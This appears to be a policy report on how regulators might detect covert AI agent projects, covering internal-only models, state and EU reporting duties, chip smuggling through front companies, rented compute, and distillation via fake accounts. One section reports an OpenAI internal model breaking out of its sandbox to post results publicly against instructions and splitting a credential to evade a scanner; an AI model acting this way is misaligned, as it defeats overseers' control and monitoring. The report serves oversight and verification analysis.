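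In a second episode, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, according to *The Optimist*, a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey. OpenAI's directors heard about it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. The discovery depended on luck and on an employee willing to talk. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. After *Vox* reported this, the company apologised, said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and released former staff from the agreements.

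### Models used only inside a company

Every commercial model exists inside the company before its release. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. An unreleased model is therefore very weak evidence of a covert project, but companies can now use such models for much more than testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, warns that a company could use its strongest systems to speed up its own research while outsiders saw only weaker products. The Institute for Progress in Washington likewise argues that automating AI research could widen the gap between internal and public models and concentrate power in one company, though it calls this risk speculative.

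The clearest public example comes from OpenAI. In May 2026 the company announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Outsiders then knew the model existed, but not how it had behaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, disclosed that the model, built to work alone for very long periods, had got round its restrictions during limited use by staff.

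In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then submitted the results to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In another case, it split an access credential into two pieces so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI stopped internal use, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that tracks whole sequences of actions and can pause them. It then restored limited access.

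By the time the company published this, the model had been back in use for several weeks. The post doesn't include the date of the pause or the number of people who had used the model. Outside participants in the GitHub project read the model's submission before OpenAI withdrew it, and several later record-setting entries credited it. They could see that the idea was useful, but not that the model had broken out of its sandbox to post it.

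OpenAI disclosed this late, but there was no sign of deception, and it published details that made it look bad. In the same month it reported a much more serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face. By August, OpenAI itself was saying in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models improve. But outsiders learned what had happened only when the company chose to tell them, and nobody can say how many similar incidents other companies have kept to themselves.

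### What present duties would reveal

No law now in force forbids AI agents, but several require AI companies to report on their strongest models. These requirements can show how much a regulator would learn if a law did forbid agents.

| Duty | Who sees | What, and when | Would an unlisted project come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | The public and the state's emergency services office | Safety plans; a report at each release; summaries of internal risk assessments, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Only through an incident or an employee |
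| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office | Registration, safety plans, and incidents within 72 hours | Only through an incident or an employee |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | Outside auditors | The company's safety practices, at each audit | Only if auditors look beyond the company's own list |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Documents, and access to a model, on request | Only if the Commission knows what to ask for |
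| Embedded evaluators, promised in September 2026 | Outside experts working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Daily work, as far as the company allows | Possibly, if they can see all computing jobs |

California's law comes closest to covering internal models. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their safety plans must address risks from internal use. These companies must also send the state a summary of any risk assessment they have made, but if managers never assess a hidden project, they have nothing to summarise. The duty to publish a report when a model is released doesn't apply to a covert project, because its model isn't released.

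The incident rules might not have forced OpenAI to report its model's behaviour. California counts it as a critical incident when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that splitting a credential in two falls short of that. The state also keeps individual reports confidential, so the public would probably not have learned any sooner. New York's deadline is shorter, but it starts only after the company has recognised an incident.

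An audit can go further than a company's statement because an auditor may ask for evidence. But an auditor who checks only the models on the company's list could miss a project left off it. To check that the list is complete, the auditor would need to compare the company's total computing use with the amount its declared projects used, and even that might not show what each job was for.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. However, the Act mostly excludes research done before a model reaches the market, and its preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes may fall outside the rules. A company could therefore stay silent about such a model, perhaps lawfully, until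 the Commission asked a question specific enough to require an answer. California's regulator needed more than a year of such questions to get Volkswagen to admit cheating on emissions tests, even though it already had measurements taken on the road.

Employees remain the most likely source of information about an unlisted project. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI research. Many insiders are therefore willing to take a public position, but signing a letter with a thousand others is much safer than exposing one's own team. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. California requires the largest developers to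 give some staff an anonymous channel whose reports reach the directors, which Volkswagen's objectors lacked. But its special protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on a hidden project would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The embedded evaluators could do more than any of these duties, because they would be present before anything went wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, but both promises are voluntary. An evaluator who only attends the meetings she is invited to and tests the models she is given would see about as much as a director does. To notice an unlisted project, she would need to see the records of every large computing job and talk to staff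 without a manager present.

An embedded evaluator would also need independence from the company that lets her in. After Volkswagen's guilty plea, the Justice Department required it to accept an independent monitor for three years. Volkswagen could propose three candidates, but the department chose among them and could reject them all. The company could not hire the monitor for at least two years after the term ended, or discuss doing so before then. Similar terms would make an embedded evaluator harder for a company to win over, but AI companies would have to accept them voluntarily, whereas Volkswagen accepted them to settle criminal charges.

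## Trade and court records on front companies and split orders

A covert project might need AI chips that its verifier doesn't know about. The best evidence of how it could get them comes from smugglers who supply Chinese buyers with chips that the United States has restricted since October 2022. An older network that sold equipment for enriching uranium used many of the same methods, and historians know more about how it ended.

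### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering company in the 1970s and took home designs for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. He used the designs, and parts from European suppliers, to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold the technology, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered about 10,000 centrifuges. The network divided the work among workshops in several countries, so most suppliers saw only a few parts that could have belonged to many kinds of machine.

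One supplier was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian subsidiary of an oil and gas services company. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged for a Dubai trading company to order 14 types of aluminium part from it. According to a February 2004 Malaysian police report, SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised the work. The police said he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file when he left in October 2003.

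Traders in Dubai sent the parts, labelled as used machine parts, on towards Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. In October 2003 the owner agreed to divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers. Some of the wooden boxes inside still had SCOPE's name on them.

Informants exposed the network, not its shipping papers. Former CIA director George Tenet wrote in his 2007 memoir that the agency had sources inside the network, and Tinner later said on Swiss television that he had passed information to the Americans. The boxes, contracts and delivery records then helped the police trace the parts back to the factory. Even with inside information, the officials at Taranto missed one container, which reached Libya. By the time of the seizure, the network had been supplying Libya for about six years.

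### How a chip-smuggling network works

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, describes the usual smuggling pattern. The network buys chips through a shell company, which exists mostly on paper, in a country where American sellers face fewer restrictions. It then sends the chips on to China, often disguised as something else. Smugglers may also split large orders among several buyers, and someone has to lie to the manufacturer about who will use the chips.

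Prosecutors in a Florida case allege that a company called Janford Realtor never completed a property deal but bought Nvidia chips and sent 400 of them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Courthouse News reports that the defendants received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and that investigators stopped two further shipments. Grunewald and Fist point out that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to uncover what it does. Payments may still expose a front company, since an estate agency with no sales has no obvious reason to receive millions of dollars from China.

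The transit country matters because a shipment there can be legal. Until November 2026, American companies needed no licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through those two countries. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of Lui's partners emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

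Order-splitting is the most weakly documented step. Prosecutors in Los Angeles allege that ALX Solutions, another Californian company, sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. The company may have split its orders deliberately, or it may have been a small dealer selling whatever stock it could find. Khan's network could hide a centrifuge by ordering its parts separately, but anyone in the trade can recognise an AI server, so a chip smuggler mostly has to divide the quantity into smaller orders.

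A reporting threshold would make splitting more attractive. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report any transfer abroad of more than 100 controlled chips within three months. An order for 2,400 chips would avoid this requirement if 24 buyers took 100 each. The agency would therefore need to add up purchases by companies that share an owner, an address or a source of money. In the ALX case, companies in Hong Kong and China made the payments, although the paperwork named other customers. Reuters reported that an American official looked for a stated customer in Singapore and found no such company at the address.

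The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the most elaborate false statement about end users. It concerns Super Micro, an American server maker that is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that Wally Liaw, a co-founder, and Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan, got a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, and supplied false records to satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff. The staff counted 2,107 servers in an on-site audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China.

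That December, before a Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels between boxes and replicas. The conspirators knew that inspectors would count machines and read labels. An inspector who switched on a few of the servers would have discovered the trick.

Relabelling may happen at any point on the route. In a Texas case investigated as Operation Gatekeeper, warehouse workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and declared the chips as "adapters". They took instructions from a group chat, which gave investigators a written record. Chinese dealers have also told journalists that they relabel shipments as tea or toys.

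### The prosecutions

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists most of the American cases from 2025 and 2026. The quantities are those prosecutors have alleged.

| Case | Date of charges or announcement | Alleged quantity or value | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | Singapore, Malaysia |
| Janford Realtor | November 2025 | 400 chips, plus two shipments that investigators stopped | Malaysia, Thailand |
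| Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, exported or attempted | Relabelled in a US warehouse |
| Super Micro staff | March 2026 | At least $510 million of servers in a few weeks | Taiwan, Southeast Asia |
| Thai front companies | March 2026 | Order for 750 servers worth $170 million | Thailand |
| Earthmade Computer | October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia, Singapore |

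Singapore's police raided 22 locations in February 2025 and charged three people over servers worth about $390 million, which a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life had supposedly bought for itself. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly reached China, according to EconoTimes. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure, and describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

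Most of these allegations remain unproven. Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026, and one defendant in Operation Gatekeeper has also pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is still at large, and a judge in one of the American cases excluded key evidence.

The Justice Department says that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It does not give a total for the diversion, but the House committee describes all $2.5 billion as diverted. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars of chips, citing the same Justice Department announcement (Lohn 2026, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He may well be right, but neither his claim nor the committee's adds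 independent evidence to the indictment.

### Trackers and location checks

American authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) relays a Reuters report that officials used them only on shipments already under investigation, including servers from Dell and Super Micro. Some trackers were as large as a smartphone and others much smaller, and officials usually hid them in the packaging. American investigators have used such devices for decades in other export cases. The trackers give direct evidence of where a box went.

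A tracker in the packaging will not follow a server that smugglers move to a new box, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case, but it would still show where the repacking took place. Smugglers also know about the method, as Reuters found in papers filed with the ALX case, where one person had warned another to check servers for trackers. Because officials choose which shipments to track, trackers can confirm a suspicion but cannot show how much smuggling occurs in shipments that nobody suspects.

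Grunewald and Fist propose checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server in Singapore could not receive a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 26 milliseconds. A reply from Kuala Lumpur could take only a few. The owner of a distant chip can add delay but cannot remove it, although someone who extracted the chip's secret key could use another machine to reply in its place.

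Bills in Congress would require this kind of security feature on exported chips. Under a tool-only rule, the feature would help find undeclared clusters, but a chip in its declared location could still run a forbidden project.

Few people are available to do checks that aren't automated. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia when Grunewald and Fist wrote. Its 2024 enforcement budget was about $55 million, while Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals.

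### From known cases to a total

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That would be between 1% and 40% of the AI training computing capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how many restricted chips are smuggled into China. It repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total. In the first of two smuggling routes, many small vendors buy through shell companies. Journalists had found about 70 vendors advertising restricted chips and verified 25 of them, so Grunewald and Fist assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each averaging between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. For the second route, they assumed that one to ten cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to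 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them to China. They gave a 75% chance that only the first route was in serious use, a 20% chance that both were, and about a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

A rough calculation shows where the median comes from. The geometric midpoints of the ranges for the first route are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month per vendor, and 75 × 130 × 12 is 117,000 chips a year. Most of the uncertainty is in the monthly sales per vendor. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, which they used as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 vendors would sell only 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the median.

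They chose a higher range partly because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger operations may have gone unreported. Those reasons are fair, but they make the median depend mostly on sales that nobody has counted. Their own search of Chinese websites found 132 listings for restricted chips, implying a stock of around 100,000, but they warn that some listings were probably fake. They also acknowledge that they focused more on how smuggling could succeed than on how it could fail.

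Court records can give a minimum count of chips. In the Earthmade case, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 a chip if each server held the typical eight. At that price, the $300 million in that case would buy about 8,500 chips, and the $510 million in the Super Micro case about 14,500. The real numbers could differ considerably, since newer chips cost more and older ones less. These two cases, the largest in the table, total roughly 23,000 chips, about a sixth of the estimated median for 2024 alone, although the shipments took place at various times from 2023 to 2025.

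The gap could mean that most smugglers escape or that the estimate is too high, and it is unclear from the cases alone which is true. Statisticians sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population by comparing two lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that journalists had identified 20 networks and prosecutors 15, with 5 on both lists. If each list were a random sample, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 5, or 60 networks. But journalists and prosecutors both find large or careless networks more easily, and prosecutors may learn of some networks from news reports. The lists would therefore overlap more than random samples would, making the estimate too low.

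The 2024 figure is also a poor guide to later years, because buyers who can get good chips legally have less reason to pay smugglers. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for selling China H200 chips, which are better than the H100s that dominated the earlier trade.

### Nvidia's objections

All the evidence that Grunewald and Fist found concerned chips made by Nvidia, which has disputed accounts of large-scale smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion and pointed out that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. The weight is a good argument against stories of chips carried in hand luggage, but it does much less to rule out dealers moving ordinary eight-chip servers by the crate.

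Grunewald and Fist note that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than local demand could explain, and infer that a reasonable share of the chips went to China. Nvidia has answered that many customers send their invoices through Singapore while the chips go elsewhere. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong also said that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales there never enter the country. Nvidia is probably right that the revenue figure is poor evidence of smuggling, but billing through Singapore also makes it harder for outsiders to see where the chips end up.

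In December 2025 *The Information* reported that smugglers had set up data centres outside China, let inspectors see them, and then dismantled them and shipped the contents to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate this and that such smuggling seemed far-fetched. Three months later, the Super Micro indictment included photographs of replica servers. It describes a warehouse, not a whole data centre, but staging equipment for inspectors no longer looks far-fetched.

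Nvidia also argues that smuggling is not worthwhile, because data centres need service and the company supports only authorised products. After Lui's arrest it called smuggling "a losing proposition", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The lack of support must reduce the value of smuggled chips somewhat, but Reuters found about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen that repair restricted Nvidia chips, one of which handled up to 500 a month. Grunewald and Fist add that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal chips did in the United States, which suggests that Chinese buyers could get them without much difficulty.

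Huang's own position seems to have moved. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, who was at the closed session, Huang told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that some American AI chips had gone to China in breach of the rules, though he did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). Nvidia's arguments don't establish whether the true number for 2024 was 10,000 or 300,000. Nvidia may not know either, because it sells most of its chips to server makers, whose machines can pass through several layers of resellers.

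### Chips made to order for someone else

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, appears to have obtained far more chips through another company's orders. Since 2020 American rules have barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from producing them for Huawei. In October 2024 researchers who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor found a TSMC-made computing die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. The House committee says that TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as its own product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

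Grunewald and Fist use a range of two to three million dies. The later Ascend 910C uses two dies per processor, and they assume that three quarters of the processors survive assembly. That gives 750,000 to 1.125 million processors, at least five times their median estimate for smuggled chips. The 910C is roughly comparable to an H100, according to the House committee. A single customer's false account of its order may therefore have given China more computing power than all chip smuggling in 2024.

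Unlike Janford Realtor, Sophgo was a real company with real products, so checking that it existed would have found nothing wrong. The finished product exposed the arrangement, because a chip's layout can show who made it. If a covert project kept its processors in its own data centre instead of selling them, nobody outside could take one apart. The foundry could still ask who was going to buy nearly three million AI dies from a little-known designer, much as UN inspectors asked about Iraq's growth media.

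The United States tightened its foundry rules in January 2025, but the House committee complains that a designer outside the approved list can still use fairly advanced production lines if its chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Splitting can get around this limit too, because a designer can put more of the smaller chips in each server.

### Rented chips

A developer can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), this was legal for Chinese companies until November 2026 because American rules controlled where a chip went and who owned it but not who used it remotely. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba was training its Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani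 Cloud. That is a quarter of the median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024, and B200s are considerably more powerful than most of the smuggled chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil unless the buyer is American. It also requires a licence to send them to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centres must also check who owns their customers.

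The threshold for remote supply is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. That is much smaller than the clusters that train the largest models, but about a hundred times the eight chips that Scher considers enough for many algorithmic discoveries. A project might also stay below the limit at each data centre by splitting its rentals among several.

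A covert agent project that rented computing power would avoid customs records and shipping papers, and would not have to hide a building. But the provider would have a contract, invoices and usage logs that it might have to show to a regulator. A front company could sign the contract, and the regulator would then have to find out who was behind the company.

The clearest case so far is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. Singapore's authorities began investigating it over possible false declarations in February 2025, and American officials inspected the site four months later. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators were still questioning Huang about Nvidia's sales to the company in December 2026. An inspector can establish in a day whether chips are in their racks, but needs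 months of customer records to learn who has been using them.

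## Reports of fake accounts and concealed recruiting

An agent project needs training data and experienced people as well as AI chips. Chips are physical goods, and even renting them involves a contract, but a project may be able to get data and people without any purchase that a verifier would notice. American AI companies say that Chinese competitors have used thousands of fake customer accounts to collect training data from their models. Taiwanese investigators say that Chinese technology companies have hired engineers in Taiwan through local firms that hid the real employer. None of the Chinese companies was breaking a rule against agents.

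### Why an agent's transcripts are valuable

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic forbids this for its Claude models and does not sell access to them in China.

A model can learn more from an agent's transcript than from a chat answer. A chat answer to a programming question shows finished code, while a transcript shows which files the agent read first, what it changed, how the test failed and what it tried next. A transcript of 40 actions contains 40 examples of choosing the next step. It often shows whether the task succeeded, so a developer can discard the failures automatically.

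Companies can also turn transcripts into training environments. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi used Claude to rebuild software environments from saved transcripts of work done in them. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which produced the scores that reinforcement learning needs. A developer would otherwise have to build these things or pay a contractor for them.

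Anthropic says its experiments showed large gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. It gave no figures, but other researchers have tested how few transcripts may be enough.

### The campaigns

Anthropic published its first accusations in February 2026 and a longer set in September. All the counts of exchanges below are minimum figures.

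| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Better versions of its own users' coding sessions |
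| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Long agentic tasks, software engineering |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Reasoning, graded answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Reasoning, from users of coding agents |

The three companies in the February report together used about 24,000 fake accounts. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic said Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That period overlaps the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added. Alibaba's daily rate in the table is about two and a half times the rate in the letter, either because Alibaba sped up or because Anthropic later traced more of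 the traffic to it.

These totals may represent far fewer tasks. If an exchange is one request and its reply, an agent that takes 40 actions to complete a task uses about 40 exchanges. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover fewer than 4 million tasks, which is still a lot of training data.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its replies as their own models' output. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fake accounts. DeepSeek selected customers who were using coding agents, which gave it the most useful kind of transcript. Real customers also bring more varied problems than a laboratory would invent, and their requests look like ordinary use because they send them for their own purposes.

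### Resellers

Chinese companies mostly reach Claude through resellers known as transfer stations, which open accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards, and sell the access. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a large market in which one wholesaler, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day. Another reseller, CloseAI, advertises distillation as a use for its service and counts Alibaba, Tencent and Peking University among its customers.

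A reseller serves the same purpose as a front company, but unlike most of the chip smugglers' shell companies, it has many genuine customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell those too. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought these transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible link to it. The shell offers only Anthropic and OpenAI models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training. This is fairly weak evidence. An independent reseller might make the same choice, because its customers can already buy Chinese models without help.

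### How Anthropic traced the accounts

Most of the accounts would have looked normal individually. The figures in the June letter average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is light use for a programmer. At the peak Anthropic described in September, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or roughly 850 each. A person typing questions wouldn't reach that, but a coding agent could in a few hours.

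Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at co-ordinated times. Elsewhere, a harmless-looking instruction to act as an expert data analyst arrived tens of thousands of times, in slightly different wording, from hundreds of accounts. To identify the companies, Anthropic compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests. Some of this data led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

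Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued their own list of warning signs in September. The signs include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Honest companies that leave agents working overnight would show some of the same signs. The agencies also suggest secretly sending suspected accounts to a weaker model or giving them altered answers, so an innocent customer could get worse results without knowing why.

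### How good the evidence is

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic has described what it found in its account records but has not released them. It also has an interest in the result, since it supports American restrictions on chip exports and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. Its June letter asked Congress to penalise the companies. But other developers have reported similar activity. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts and said that such attacks did not come only from China.

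The American government has endorsed the accusations, but with at least one mistake. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the three agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but the dates can't be right as written. Since the AI companies hold the records, the agencies probably relied on them for much of their information, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation.

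The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent (Chan, 2026). He said that the campaigns were serious and that Chinese laboratories had also published real innovations of their own. The number of exchanges measures how much a company collected, but nobody outside these companies knows how much their models improved as a result.

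The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Alibaba did not answer questions from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. Distillation is common, but that doesn't explain the fake accounts. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, saying it copied song lyrics to train Claude, and Anthropic argues that this was fair use.

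It is also unclear whether distilling a competitor's model is illegal in the United States. Lohn says the laws on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage may not cover it. Using stolen cards is a crime whatever the purpose, but a project that paid its bills and lied only about its plans might have done no more than breach a contract.

### Hidden employers

Taiwan has the longest public record of companies that hid who was hiring. Chinese companies need government approval to operate there, and the authorities seldom allow them to recruit chip engineers. In March 2021 prosecutors in New Taipei accused Bitmain, a Chinese maker of bitcoin-mining machines, of using two local companies to hire more than 100 engineers to work on its AI chips. In April 2022 an official at Taiwan's Investigation Bureau told Reuters that the bureau suspected about 100 Chinese companies of illegal recruiting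 and that prosecutors had charged seven since the start of 2021. That year Taiwan raised the maximum prison sentence for running an unapproved Chinese business from one year to three.

In March 2025 the bureau announced that it was investigating 11 more companies. Its agents had searched 34 places and questioned 90 people. It said SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had used a company registered in Samoa to open a Taiwanese subsidiary that passed as an ordinary foreign investment. These are investigators' allegations, not court findings, and most of the cases concern chip engineers rather than people who train AI models.

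Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese project to build the machines that print the most advanced chips had recruited former engineers of ASML, the only company that sells such machines, to a laboratory in Shenzhen. One engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the laboratory, he recognised former colleagues who were also using false names.

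In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, he took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. Prosecutors said he had also founded his own company and that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office while he was in China. Google searched his network records only after learning in late 2023 that he had presented this company to investors in Beijing. It found uploads that had begun in May 2022.

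### What the victim can see

A covert agent project could use the same methods to get transcripts, practice tasks and skilled staff without shipping anything that customs could inspect. But anyone who copies a model through fake accounts has to send requests that the model's owner can read. SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor its training runs. DeepSeek's forwarded requests included working passwords for a Russian government database, according to Anthropic. A verifier with access to such requests might learn about a covert project from them.

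The model's owner would see much less if the project bought transcripts that a reseller had saved, because the original requests came from ordinary users. A project that distilled a freely downloadable model on its own computers would send the developer no requests at all. Transcripts can also be stored indefinitely, so a company could collect them while agents were legal, and the provider might have deleted the account records by the time a ban made them relevant. A tool-only rule would need to specify how long providers must keep such records.

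A model copied from another may show traces of the original. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek's R1 had patterns of reasoning and phrasing consistent with OpenAI's own models. Some of this similarity could be innocent, because the internet contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and any model trained on web pages will pick up some of its habits. A covert project would keep its model private, so OpenAI could not examine it.

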